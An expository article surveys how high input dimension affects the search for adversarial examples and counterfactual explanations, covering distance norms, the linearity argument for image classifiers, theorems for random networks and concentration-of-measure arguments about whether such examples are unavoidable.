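# How high input dimension affects the search for adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

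## The search for the nearest input with a different label

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and assigns it one label from a fixed set. The program receives the input as a list of numbers, whose length is the input dimension, d. A loan application may have a d of ten or twenty, while a 224 × 224 pixel colour image, with three brightness values per pixel, has a d of 150,528.

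Researchers in two fields study how little an input must change before a classifier gives it a different label. Those in computer security look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would still read them correctly but the classifier gets them wrong. Those who work on explaining automated decisions look for counterfactual explanations, which may show a person what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. A high input dimension gives both groups many more changes to try, yet for images a very small change is often enough.

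### One optimisation problem

Write x for the original input, δ for the change, f for the classifier and t for the label wanted. Both groups then face the same problem:

minimise cost(δ) subject to f(x + δ) = t

The decision region of label t is the set of inputs that f labels t, and its decision boundary is the surface where that region ends. The search is for the smallest change that moves the input across a decision boundary.

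Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posed this problem for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that named adversarial examples. They measured δ by its straight-line length and required every pixel to stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so that the result was still an image. Because the problem is hard to solve exactly in general, they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty that shrinks as the network's output moves towards t. They then minimised a weighted sum of penalty and length, adjusting the weight until the label flipped. For neural networks this gives only an approximate minimum. On AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, they changed correctly labelled photographs into near-identical ones that the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image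 file.

The loan version comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A bank refuses a loan to an applicant whose income is £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have made the loan if the income had been £45,000. To find such explanations, they too minimised a penalty plus a distance, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + distance(x, x′), where x′ is the altered input, f(x′) the model's score, y′ the desired score, and λ a weight that they raised until the score was close enough to y′. They described an adversarial perturbation, defined as the smallest change that flips the classification, as "a counterfactual by a different name", a claim that later writers dispute. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) still formally defines the classic counterfactual as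 the constrained problem above, but leaves open the function to be minimised, because it depends on what a change would demand of the person concerned.

### Measuring the change

Most work measures the cost with one of four norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the inputs that changed, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the straight-line length, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared ℓ2 length divided by d, so it measures change per input. The norms can disagree wildly when d is large, as two changes to a 224 by 224 colour image show:

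| Change (values run from 0 to 1) | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0000066 |
| Every value moves by 1/255 | 150,528 | 590 | 1.52 | 0.0039 | 0.0000154 |

In a 224 × 224 RGB image, changing one colour value by 255 and changing every colour value by 1 are changes of similar size in ℓ2. In ℓ1 the second change is 590 times larger, and in ℓ∞ it is 255 times smaller. The second change is also invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the Inception v3 network misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They measured distance in ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because earlier work did, and took no position on which comes closest to human perception.

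Researchers often fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed in the chosen norm, and measure how often the classifier fails within it. Alternatively, they measure the smallest change that alters each input's label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives one argument for a particular budget. An 8-bit image file discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not change its label when no pixel changes by more than that. The paper's best-known demonstration used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet gave to an image. This budget was the size of one 1/255 step after the network's rescaling of the pixels.

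In tables of personal data, units differ from column to column, and the choice of norm can determine the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, unscaled squared ℓ2 distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, but this distance counted one grade point, a huge difference between students, the same as one exam mark. When they used ℓ1 instead and divided each change by the input's typical spread (its median absolute deviation), the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34. They prefer this distance partly because ℓ1 tends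 to leave most inputs unchanged, and explanations that mention only one or two changes are easier to follow.

### Targets and access

A targeted search looks for the nearest input with one particular label, as in the ostrich case, while an untargeted search looks for the nearest input with any label other than the current one. Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted search can be done by running a targeted search for every other label and keeping the closest result, so the minimum distance for an untargeted search is never larger than for a targeted one. When a decision has only two outcomes, such as a loan, the two searches are the same.

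Searches also differ in how much access the searcher has to the model. In white-box search, the searcher has the model and can compute its gradient, a list of d slopes showing how the score responds to a small rise in each input. In black-box search, the searcher can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and each submission is called a query. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, also list a grey-box case, in which the searcher has partial information, such as the source of the training data. Carlini and Wagner assumed full access, arguing that an attacker without it can train a substitute model, attack that, and transfer the result. In Wachter and colleagues' work on counterfactuals, the model is the "black box" of the paper's title only to the person who receives the explanation, since their search used a gradient-based optimiser and needed a differentiable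 model.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

So far "the classifier gets it wrong" has done duty for several conditions. Let c(x) be the true label of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by the label with which each paper compares the new prediction f(x′):

- changed prediction: f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the classifier's answer differs from its earlier answer;
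- error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer is wrong for the altered input;
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer is wrong for the original input.

The three definitions coincide if the classifier labels x correctly and no change within the budget alters the true label. Both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and invisible changes to photographs, so *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

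In other cases, the three definitions give different results. A perfect classifier, for example, has no error region, so it has no adversarial examples at any distance under the second definition, but under the other two every input close to a true class boundary counts as one.

Diochnos and colleagues also analyzed an imperfect classifier whose inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, with distance measured by the number of bits flipped. Suppose the true label is "yes" exactly when five particular bits are all 1, but the classifier has learned to require those five and 95 others. About half of these 100 bits are 0 in a typical input, so changing the prediction takes about 50 flips on average. Producing an error takes at most six flips, by their bound. Setting the five relevant bits to 1 makes the true label "yes" while the classifier still predicts "no". The classifier is therefore very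 robust under the first definition, which counts the flips needed to change the prediction, but fragile under the second, which counts the flips needed to produce an error. They recommend the second definition as the default when the goal is to guarantee a misclassification.

A counterfactual explanation requires only that the model give the altered input a different label, and the true class may change too. Someone who earns £45,000 may really be a better credit risk than someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is still valid. But an altered photograph is no longer an adversarial example in the ordinary sense if its true class changes.

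### What a large d does to space

If each of d inputs can take m values, there are mᵈ possible inputs. With ten values each, three inputs have 1,000 combinations and twenty have 10²⁰. For the 224 by 224 color image with 256 brightness levels per channel, the count has more than 362,000 digits. Even if each value may only stay the same or move one step up or down, about 10^71,820 candidates remain.

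Volume behaves the same way. Multiplying the radius of a ball by r multiplies its volume by r to the power d. It follows that over 99% of a unit ball's volume lies within 5/d of its surface (an exercise in Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability*, 2025). For the image, that is the outermost 0.003% of the radius. Changes sampled uniformly from an ℓ2 budget will therefore almost always use nearly the whole budget.

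Distances between random points become nearly equal as the dimension d grows. If the coordinates of two points are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the squared difference in each coordinate averages 1/6, so the points lie about √(d/6) apart. The spread in that distance stays near 0.24 however large d becomes. At d = 10 the distance is about 1.3, and the spread is nearly a fifth of it. At d = 150,528 the distance is 158.4 and the spread is only about 0.15% of it, so the nearest of many random points is barely nearer than the farthest. The effect is considerably weaker in real data, because the coordinates are correlated.

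The ℓ2 length of a typical input grows as √d. Vaswani's lecture slides, *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML*, state that the length of a random vector with independent coordinates of unit variance stays within a roughly constant distance of √d. For a square colour image with uniformly random pixels, the length is √(d/3), which equals the side in pixels, 64 for a 64 by 64 image and 224 for a 224 by 224 one. The length of a photograph is also √d times its root-mean-square pixel value, so a higher-resolution version of the same picture is a longer vector. A fixed ℓ2 distance is therefore a smaller fraction of the image's length as resolution rises. A distortion of 0.0065 per value, as in the ostrich images, has an ℓ2 length of about 2.5 at d = 150,528, roughly 1% of the length of a random image that size.

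Fix a direction u of length 1, and build a random direction v by setting each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d by coin toss. Their dot product is a sum of d terms that average zero, and its variance is 1/d, so its typical size is 1/√d. For the image, that is 0.0026, so a random step of length 1 typically moves about 0.0026 along any direction chosen beforehand. Lecture notes from the University of Washington use the same construction to prove that d-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.

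Szegedy and colleagues' measurements on handwritten digits (d = 784) fit this well. On one of their networks, changes chosen by the optimiser and averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused 4.3%. The noise of 0.3 has a length of about 8.4, but it moves the image only about 0.3 along any one fixed direction. The optimised change has a length of about 1.8, all of it in the direction the optimiser chose.

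### Harder to exhaust, easier to cross

Trying every input is infeasible at these sizes, and trying random ones is not much better. On images, though, measurements suggest that the nearest input with a different label gets closer, in MSE, as d grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to several sizes, trained separate classifiers at each size, and recorded the MSE at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Between 64 and 400 pixels a side, d rises from 12,288 to 480,000. For the most robust classifier at each size, the MSE needed fell about sixfold on photographs of food and more than twentyfold on a task of identifying which AI generator made an image.

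The closeness is relative to the length of the image. On the food photographs, the ℓ2 length of the change rose from about 2.0 to about 5.2, while that of the images grew more than sixfold.

Whether such a change exists, whether it is easy to find, whether it is the smallest possible and whether it is meaningful are four separate questions. Diochnos and colleagues stress that their definitions require only that a suitable x′ exists within the budget. Arguments from concentration of measure (the tendency of most points in a high-dimensional distribution to lie close to any sizeable set) address this question of existence. Finding x′ may still be computationally infeasible, and a failed search does not prove that no such x′ exists. Defensive distillation, for example, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it on every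 image they tried.

Finding an input with a different label gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Artelt and colleagues note that existing counterfactual methods usually return a change that works but don't guarantee that it is the smallest. Deciding whether any change of size at most k alters the label is called the minimum change problem.

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial images fall slightly outside the space of real images. They argued that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the original input. They did not think counterfactuals could reliably serve as explanations for data like photographs until researchers could better characterise which points in the space of such data are real.

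## Why many small changes add up in locally linear models

A linear classifier multiplies each of its d inputs by a fixed weight and adds the products to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. It picks one of two labels by the sign of the score. Suppose every input moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score. Each move adds ε times the size of that input's weight, so the score rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). If d is large, the score can change a great deal even though no single input has changed visibly.

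Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks have adversarial examples mainly because many small input changes add up in a locally linear model. Earlier explanations relied on overfitting and the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Their argument uses an ℓ∞ budget, which lets each input coordinate change by up to ε, whatever the input dimension d. Within this budget, the change that raises a linear score the most is ε·sign(w), which adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. If the weights have average absolute value m, this raises the score by εmd, which is proportional to d when ε and m are fixed.

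The argument is less certain for neural networks than for linear models. Designers build many networks from units that are linear over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. The argument goes that the network should therefore behave, near any one input, like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. This suggests the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs only one gradient computation. It moves each input coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the training loss, which is the penalty for a wrong answer.

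Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, which visibly changes the images but leaves the digits legible. A linear classifier then misclassified 99.9% of the digits, and a maxout network, whose units are piecewise linear, misclassified 89.4%. The attack would rarely work if the linear approximation were useless, but because the change is so large, these results are only weak evidence of how the models behave very close to an input.

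### A worked example

The 224 × 224 colour image used earlier has d = 150,528 values. We can rescale them to have mean 0 and typical size 1, and set every weight to +1 or −1. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, most of the terms in the score cancel, and a typical score has a magnitude of about √d, or 388.

Moving every input by 0.01 in the worst direction changes the score by 0.01 × 150,528, or about 1,505, which is nearly four times the typical score. If a coin toss decides each input's direction instead, most of the moves cancel and the score changes by only about 0.01 × 388, or 3.9. The two changes to the inputs are the same size in every norm. For pixels whose standard deviation is a fifth of the range from black to white, each move is about half a brightness step.

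With the same ε and 100 inputs, the worst change moves the score by 1, against a typical score of 10. With 10,000 inputs, both are 100. The worst change grows in proportion to d and the typical score in proportion to √d, so their ratio is ε√d. For any fixed ε, the worst change therefore exceeds the typical score once d is large enough.

### The smallest change in each norm

The same reasoning works for other norms. If a change δ has ℓp norm at most ε, it can add at most ε‖w‖_q to a linear score, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every input by ε, so the largest increase is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best change points along w, and the largest increase is ε times the ℓ2 norm of w. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best change alters only the input whose weight is largest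 in absolute value.

Cancelling a score s therefore takes a change of at least |s|/‖w‖_q. For the image above, with a score of 388, this gives:

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Smallest change that cancels the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 150,528 | 0.0026 | every input moves by 0.0026 |
| ℓ2 | 388 | 1 | the same change |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 388 | one input moves by 388 |

The last change is useless in practice because no pixel can take such a value. The ℓ2 change has length 1, while the image has length 388.

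Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extend the rule to differentiable networks by replacing w with the gradient of the loss. The rule then holds only approximately, for changes small enough that the gradient stays about the same. Applied to the score instead of the loss, the rule gives the usual local estimate of the margin, which is the score divided by the length of its gradient.

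### Why random noise has to be so much longer

A random change has only about 1/√d of its length along any fixed direction, so it has to be about √d times as long as the best change to move the score equally far. In the example, the random change would need a length of 388, which is as long as the image.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this √d rule for linear classifiers and extended it to nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries curve little relative to the distance from the input. For a single random direction, the rule holds only up to sizeable constant factors, because the direction may be almost parallel to the boundary. They call the result a "blessing of dimensionality" because a classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise even at inputs very close to its boundary.

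Their experiments tested a more general version of the single-direction rule, in which the search may use any direction within a random subspace of m dimensions and the predicted factor is √(d/m). On four trained image networks, the measured averages were within 10% of the prediction. Even the smallest subspaces had d/100 dimensions, about 1,500 for an image of this size, so the results support the single-direction rule only indirectly.

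For the same reason, training with random noise does little to protect a model against adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of the same ℓ∞ size as the attack, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked digits, about as many as without the noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

### Whether the score grows as well

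The weights in the worked example were unrelated to the image, but a trained classifier's weights should be closely related to it. Tanay and Griffin (2016) base an objection on this in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The score w·x is a sum of d terms, just like the change w·η. If extra inputs have the same distributions of weights and pixel values as the old ones, they argue, both sums grow in proportion to d, so their ratio stays constant.

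The angle θ between w and x determines which account is right. For a linear classifier with no constant term, the ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is ‖x‖·|cos θ|. If w is unrelated to x, |cos θ| is about 1/√d and the distance is about ‖x‖/√d, as in the example. But if w matches a pattern that runs through the whole image, the angle need not change as d grows, so the distance can stay the same fraction of ‖x‖.

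Tanay and Griffin constructed a case of the second kind. Their images have 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear classifier on 5,000 images of each class, and it learned weights near 0 on the left and equal weights on the right. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would then also see an image halfway between the classes. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, but it has no adversarial examples. (They also found that enlarging handwritten digits left the visible size of the necessary change about the same.)

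I think this shows that linearity and high dimension lead to adversarial examples only if the classifier is also sensitive to directions that contribute little to its score.

### Gradients before and after training

Neural networks start training with random weights, which are of the unrelated kind. Practitioners usually scale them so that signals keep about the same strength from layer to layer, which makes a typical weight on one of d inputs about 1/√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the average weight m in the linear argument therefore shrinks as d grows. The worst change to the score is then ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d, rather than proportional to d. In the worked example, this scaling divides every weight by 388, so the typical score becomes 1 and the worst change 3.9, and their ratio stays the same.

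They proved that this √d growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows as √d, while its ℓ2 norm does not depend on d. The conclusion is the same for an ℓ2 attack, because the ℓ2 length of a fixed change per pixel also grows as √d. The number and width of the layers hardly matter, because a gradient is a sum over all paths from an input to the output, and the standard scaling of the weights exactly offsets the number of paths.

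The proof assumes that the weights are uncorrelated, with mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. It also assumes that half of the units are off, regardless of the weights. The theorems cover fully connected and convolutional networks, but not residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers. Training breaks the assumptions about the weights, so experiments have to test whether the growth persists after training.

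Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels. They trained separate convolutional networks at each size, all with the same number of parameters. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but with ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and networks trained on larger images were easier to attack.

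The copied pixels contain no new information, so this growth is not inherent to the task. A 256 × 256 image has 64 copies of each original pixel. A linear classifier could give each copy 1/64 of the original weight, which would leave both the score and the ℓ1 norm of the weights unchanged. An ℓ∞ attack would then do no more damage than on the small image.

Ordinary training does not necessarily produce such weights. For example, in a fully connected first layer, the weights on identical copies of a pixel always receive identical updates. Random differences between their starting values therefore persist unless some other part of the training shrinks them, and an attacker can exploit these differences by giving the copies different values.

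As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues strengthened adversarial training, the growth with d slowed and eventually disappeared, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall. They also found that during training the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images, where they again increased as √d. The networks may therefore keep much of their initial sensitivity away from the training data.

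### Theorems for random networks

In an approximately linear network, a large gradient at x guarantees a nearby adversarial example only if the gradient stays roughly the same all the way to the boundary. Several theorems show that it does in networks with random weights.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) explains why a network can be nearly linear between an input and the decision boundary. For an input of length √d and a random two-layer network with smooth units, the network's score and the length of its gradient are both typically around 1, so a linear estimate puts the boundary at a distance of about 1. Over that distance the gradient changes by only about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network is therefore almost linear there, and one gradient step crosses the boundary. ReLU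 networks need a separate proof because their gradients are discontinuous.

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these results in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, assuming that each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) replaced this assumption with a much weaker condition on the widths in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a similar result for convolutional networks, which have long been standard for images, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

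| Result | Random network | Main condition on layer widths | Search that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer far narrower than the last | many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, ReLU or smooth units | less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat more than d | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | no layer exponentially wider than another | one gradient step |
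| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth units, fixed depth | little growth from layer to layer | one gradient step |

In each case the change has an ℓ2 length of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors in the earliest result. For convolutional networks, this form of the bound also requires that most input values are not close to zero. Daniely and Mehalel note that this length is essentially the shortest possible, since even a random linear classifier requires a change of that order.

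The theorems hold for most random weights at any fixed non-zero input, so they need no assumption about the data distribution. They apply even to tasks for which a robust classifier exists. But Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random ReLU network becomes nearly constant if its depth grows as a suitable power of d, and a constant function has no adversarial examples.

The theorems describe how distances scale but provide little information about a network of any particular size. For instance, the proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the narrowest layer's width to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers, so no practical network is wide enough to meet this condition.

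### Whether trained networks are locally linear

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Some measurements suggest they do. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, scaling each image to length 28 so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) report in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that the gradients of fully trained ReLU networks are nearly constant around their inputs.

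There is also indirect evidence from a larger network. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet50, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, altering only a random subset of the inputs. The attack's success rate depended on the budget and the size of the subset as a linear model predicts.

The most direct test found evidence against local linearity. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method that finds every piece along a straight line. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the line from an image to its fast gradient sign version crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The networks could still be nearly linear if those pieces had similar slopes,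 so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was more than 250%.

For those networks, this rules out a strict version of the linear explanation, in which the gradient at the image describes the whole path. The attack can work even if the gradient changes along the path, because the change in the score is exactly the average of ∇f·δ, which depends only on the gradient's component in the direction of δ. The rest of the gradient can vary widely without stopping the attack. A decision boundary can also be nearly flat, as Fawzi and colleagues found in two-dimensional slices, even if the score changes unevenly on the way to it.

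Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same change in input. This suggests that linearity alone does not cause adversarial examples. A perfectly linear function can be hard to attack if its gradient is small, because the distance from an input to the boundary is the function's score divided by the length of its gradient.

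## Whether high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Linearity and large gradients are properties of particular classifiers, so a better classifier might lack them. In 2018 several groups claimed more broadly that in many high-dimensional spaces a classifier of any design has adversarial examples, because concentration of measure puts nearly every point close to any region of reasonable size.

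### The concentration function

Start with a set A of inputs and add every point within a distance ε of it. The enlarged set, A_ε, is the ε-expansion of A. If μ(A) is the probability that a random input falls in A, the concentration function is

α(ε) = the largest value of 1 − μ(A_ε) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2

The concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of inputs that can lie more than ε away from a set containing half of them. If α(ε) is close to 0 for a small ε, nearly all inputs lie within ε of every such set.

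The surface of a sphere of radius 1 shows how this depends on dimension. By the isoperimetric inequality, of all the sets that cover half the surface, a hemisphere grows the least when we add every point within a given distance of the set. In three dimensions, adding the points within 0.1 of a hemisphere brings it to 55% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, it brings it to about 99%, because nearly all points are close to the hemisphere's edge. A random point's coordinate along any one axis is typically only 1/√500, or 0.045.

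For points drawn uniformly at random from the unit cube, where each of the d values lies between 0 and 1, α(ε) is at most e^(−πε²) in ℓ2 distance, whatever the dimension. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one brightness step moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.52. At that distance the bound is 0.0007, so if a set fills half of the cube, more than 99.9% of the cube lies within 1.52 of the set.

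A classifier's errors usually take up far less than half the space. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) handles this by expanding the error region twice. Suppose 1% of inputs are errors, and choose a distance b for which α(b) is below 1%. Expanding the error region by b must then cover more than half of the inputs. Otherwise, the inputs left outside would make up at least half, and expanding them by b would cover more than 99% of all inputs. That expansion would have to overlap the error region, so some error would lie within b of an input left outside. This is a contradiction, because every input left outside is further than b from every error. A second expansion then covers nearly all of the inputs.

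The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error region or how the classifier works, but it requires that the classifier make some errors.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task whose data distribution they knew exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it came from. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

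They next ran a gradient search that could move only along the surface of a sphere, so the true label never changed. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest misclassified point the search found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

When they repeated the training in 10 to 90 dimensions, the search eventually found no errors, though this does not prove there were none. At 100 dimensions the average distance was about 0.7.

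A simpler network helps explain how errors can be so rare yet so close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ aᵢzᵢ² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient aᵢ is between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, most of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so the wrong coefficients average out and the sum is about right. An attacker can shift the point's length into the directions where the coefficients are wrong. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on a continuous supply of new points, all the coefficients fell within the range and the network had no adversarial examples.

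They also proved that for any classifier on this task with an error rate of q on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√d, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. At d = 500, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only about doubles the limit. Networks of three quite different designs came close to the limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure.

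In this task, high dimension makes even a tiny error rate dangerous, but it doesn't make errors unavoidable. A program that classifies each input by whether its length is above or below 1.15 makes no errors in any dimension.

### Theorems for any classifier

The error-region theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues applies to any data distribution with a small enough concentration function. Mathematicians have proved this property for many families of distributions, including uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, and Gaussian distributions with equal variance in every direction. For a classifier with a fixed error rate on these distributions, the nearest error to almost every input is at about 1/√d of the typical distance between inputs, where d is the input dimension.

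The theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* also covers inputs whose d values are statistically independent, with distance measured by the number of values changed. If such inputs have 150,528 values each and the classifier errs on 1% of them, the theorem implies that changing at most 1,178 values (0.8%) per input can make it err on 99%. The theorem proves only that such changes exist, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find them in polynomial time.

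Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem that covers perfect classifiers as well. They use the corrupted-instance definition, so a change counts even if it alters the true class. Inputs lie in the unit cube, and U is the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in it. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over a thousandth of it has U = 1,000. If the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube, then with probability at least

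1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

it either mislabels a random input from the class or gives another label to some point within an ℓ2 distance of ε. (The published statement has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof gives −πε².)

In the proof, the points with other labels fill at least half of the cube, so their ε-expansion misses only a tiny volume. The safe inputs all lie in that leftover volume, so an input drawn from the class is safe with probability at most U times that volume.

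For a change with an MSE of γ, ε² equals dγ, and the bound becomes 1 − U·e^(−πdγ)/(2π√(dγ)). If U stays fixed as d grows, this approaches 1 for any γ above zero, so the argument that high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable depends on whether U stays fixed.

### Where the premises can fail

U is 1 only if the images in a class look like television static, with each pixel value independent of its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so a class occupies a small part of the cube and U can be very large.

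Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the data distribution matters more than the dimension. They considered images of handwritten digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies, which multiplies the dimension d by b². They proved that if every classifier for the small digits is vulnerable to changes of length ε, every classifier for the large ones is vulnerable to changes of length bε, and vice versa. The Euclidean length of the image also grows by a factor of b, so the change is the same size relative to the image. The MSE is the same too, because the squared length of the change and the number of pixels both grow by a factor of b².

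One direction holds because any classifier for small digits also works on large ones if each block is first averaged back into a single pixel. Averaging shrinks the length of a change by a factor of at least b, so a change of length bε to the large image becomes a change of length at most ε to the small one. In the theorem, U grows with the enlargement at exactly the rate that cancels the effect of a higher d.

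Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56, where d is 3,136, with CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Two datasets are weak evidence at best for that explanation, but dimension can't account for the difference.

The norm matters too. From any point in the cube, an ℓ2 change of length 0.5 is enough to reach the half where one particular value is below 0.5, and in a large image that change is tiny by MSE. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can reach that half from only another 3% of the cube. The cube theorem is also weak for ℓ∞, since its bound at that budget is below zero even for uniform data.

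A classifier might also output "don't know" for some inputs. If it does so over most of the cube, the regions with real labels can be too small for the theorem to apply. An attacker could still move photographs into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful without producing wrong answers.

### Robust classifiers and localised data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, started from the observation that people classify photographs well despite small ℓ2 changes. If a robust classifier for photographs exists, photographs must violate the premises of the impossibility theorems, and Pal and colleagues investigated how.

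Suppose that, for all but a fraction δ of inputs, a classifier gives the correct label to every point within ε. Then at least one class is provably localised, meaning that a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in a set of volume at most C·e^(−dε), where d is the input dimension and C is the volume of the region with that label. This is because the safe inputs lie outside a rim of thickness ε just inside the region's boundary, and in high dimension that rim contains almost all of the region's volume, as it does for a ball.

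This conclusion comes partly from Pal and colleagues' assumption that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, at least ε from its edge. That places the inputs in a ball of radius 1 − ε, so they are localised to a similar degree whether or not a robust classifier exists. The existence of a robust classifier tightens the estimate only through C.

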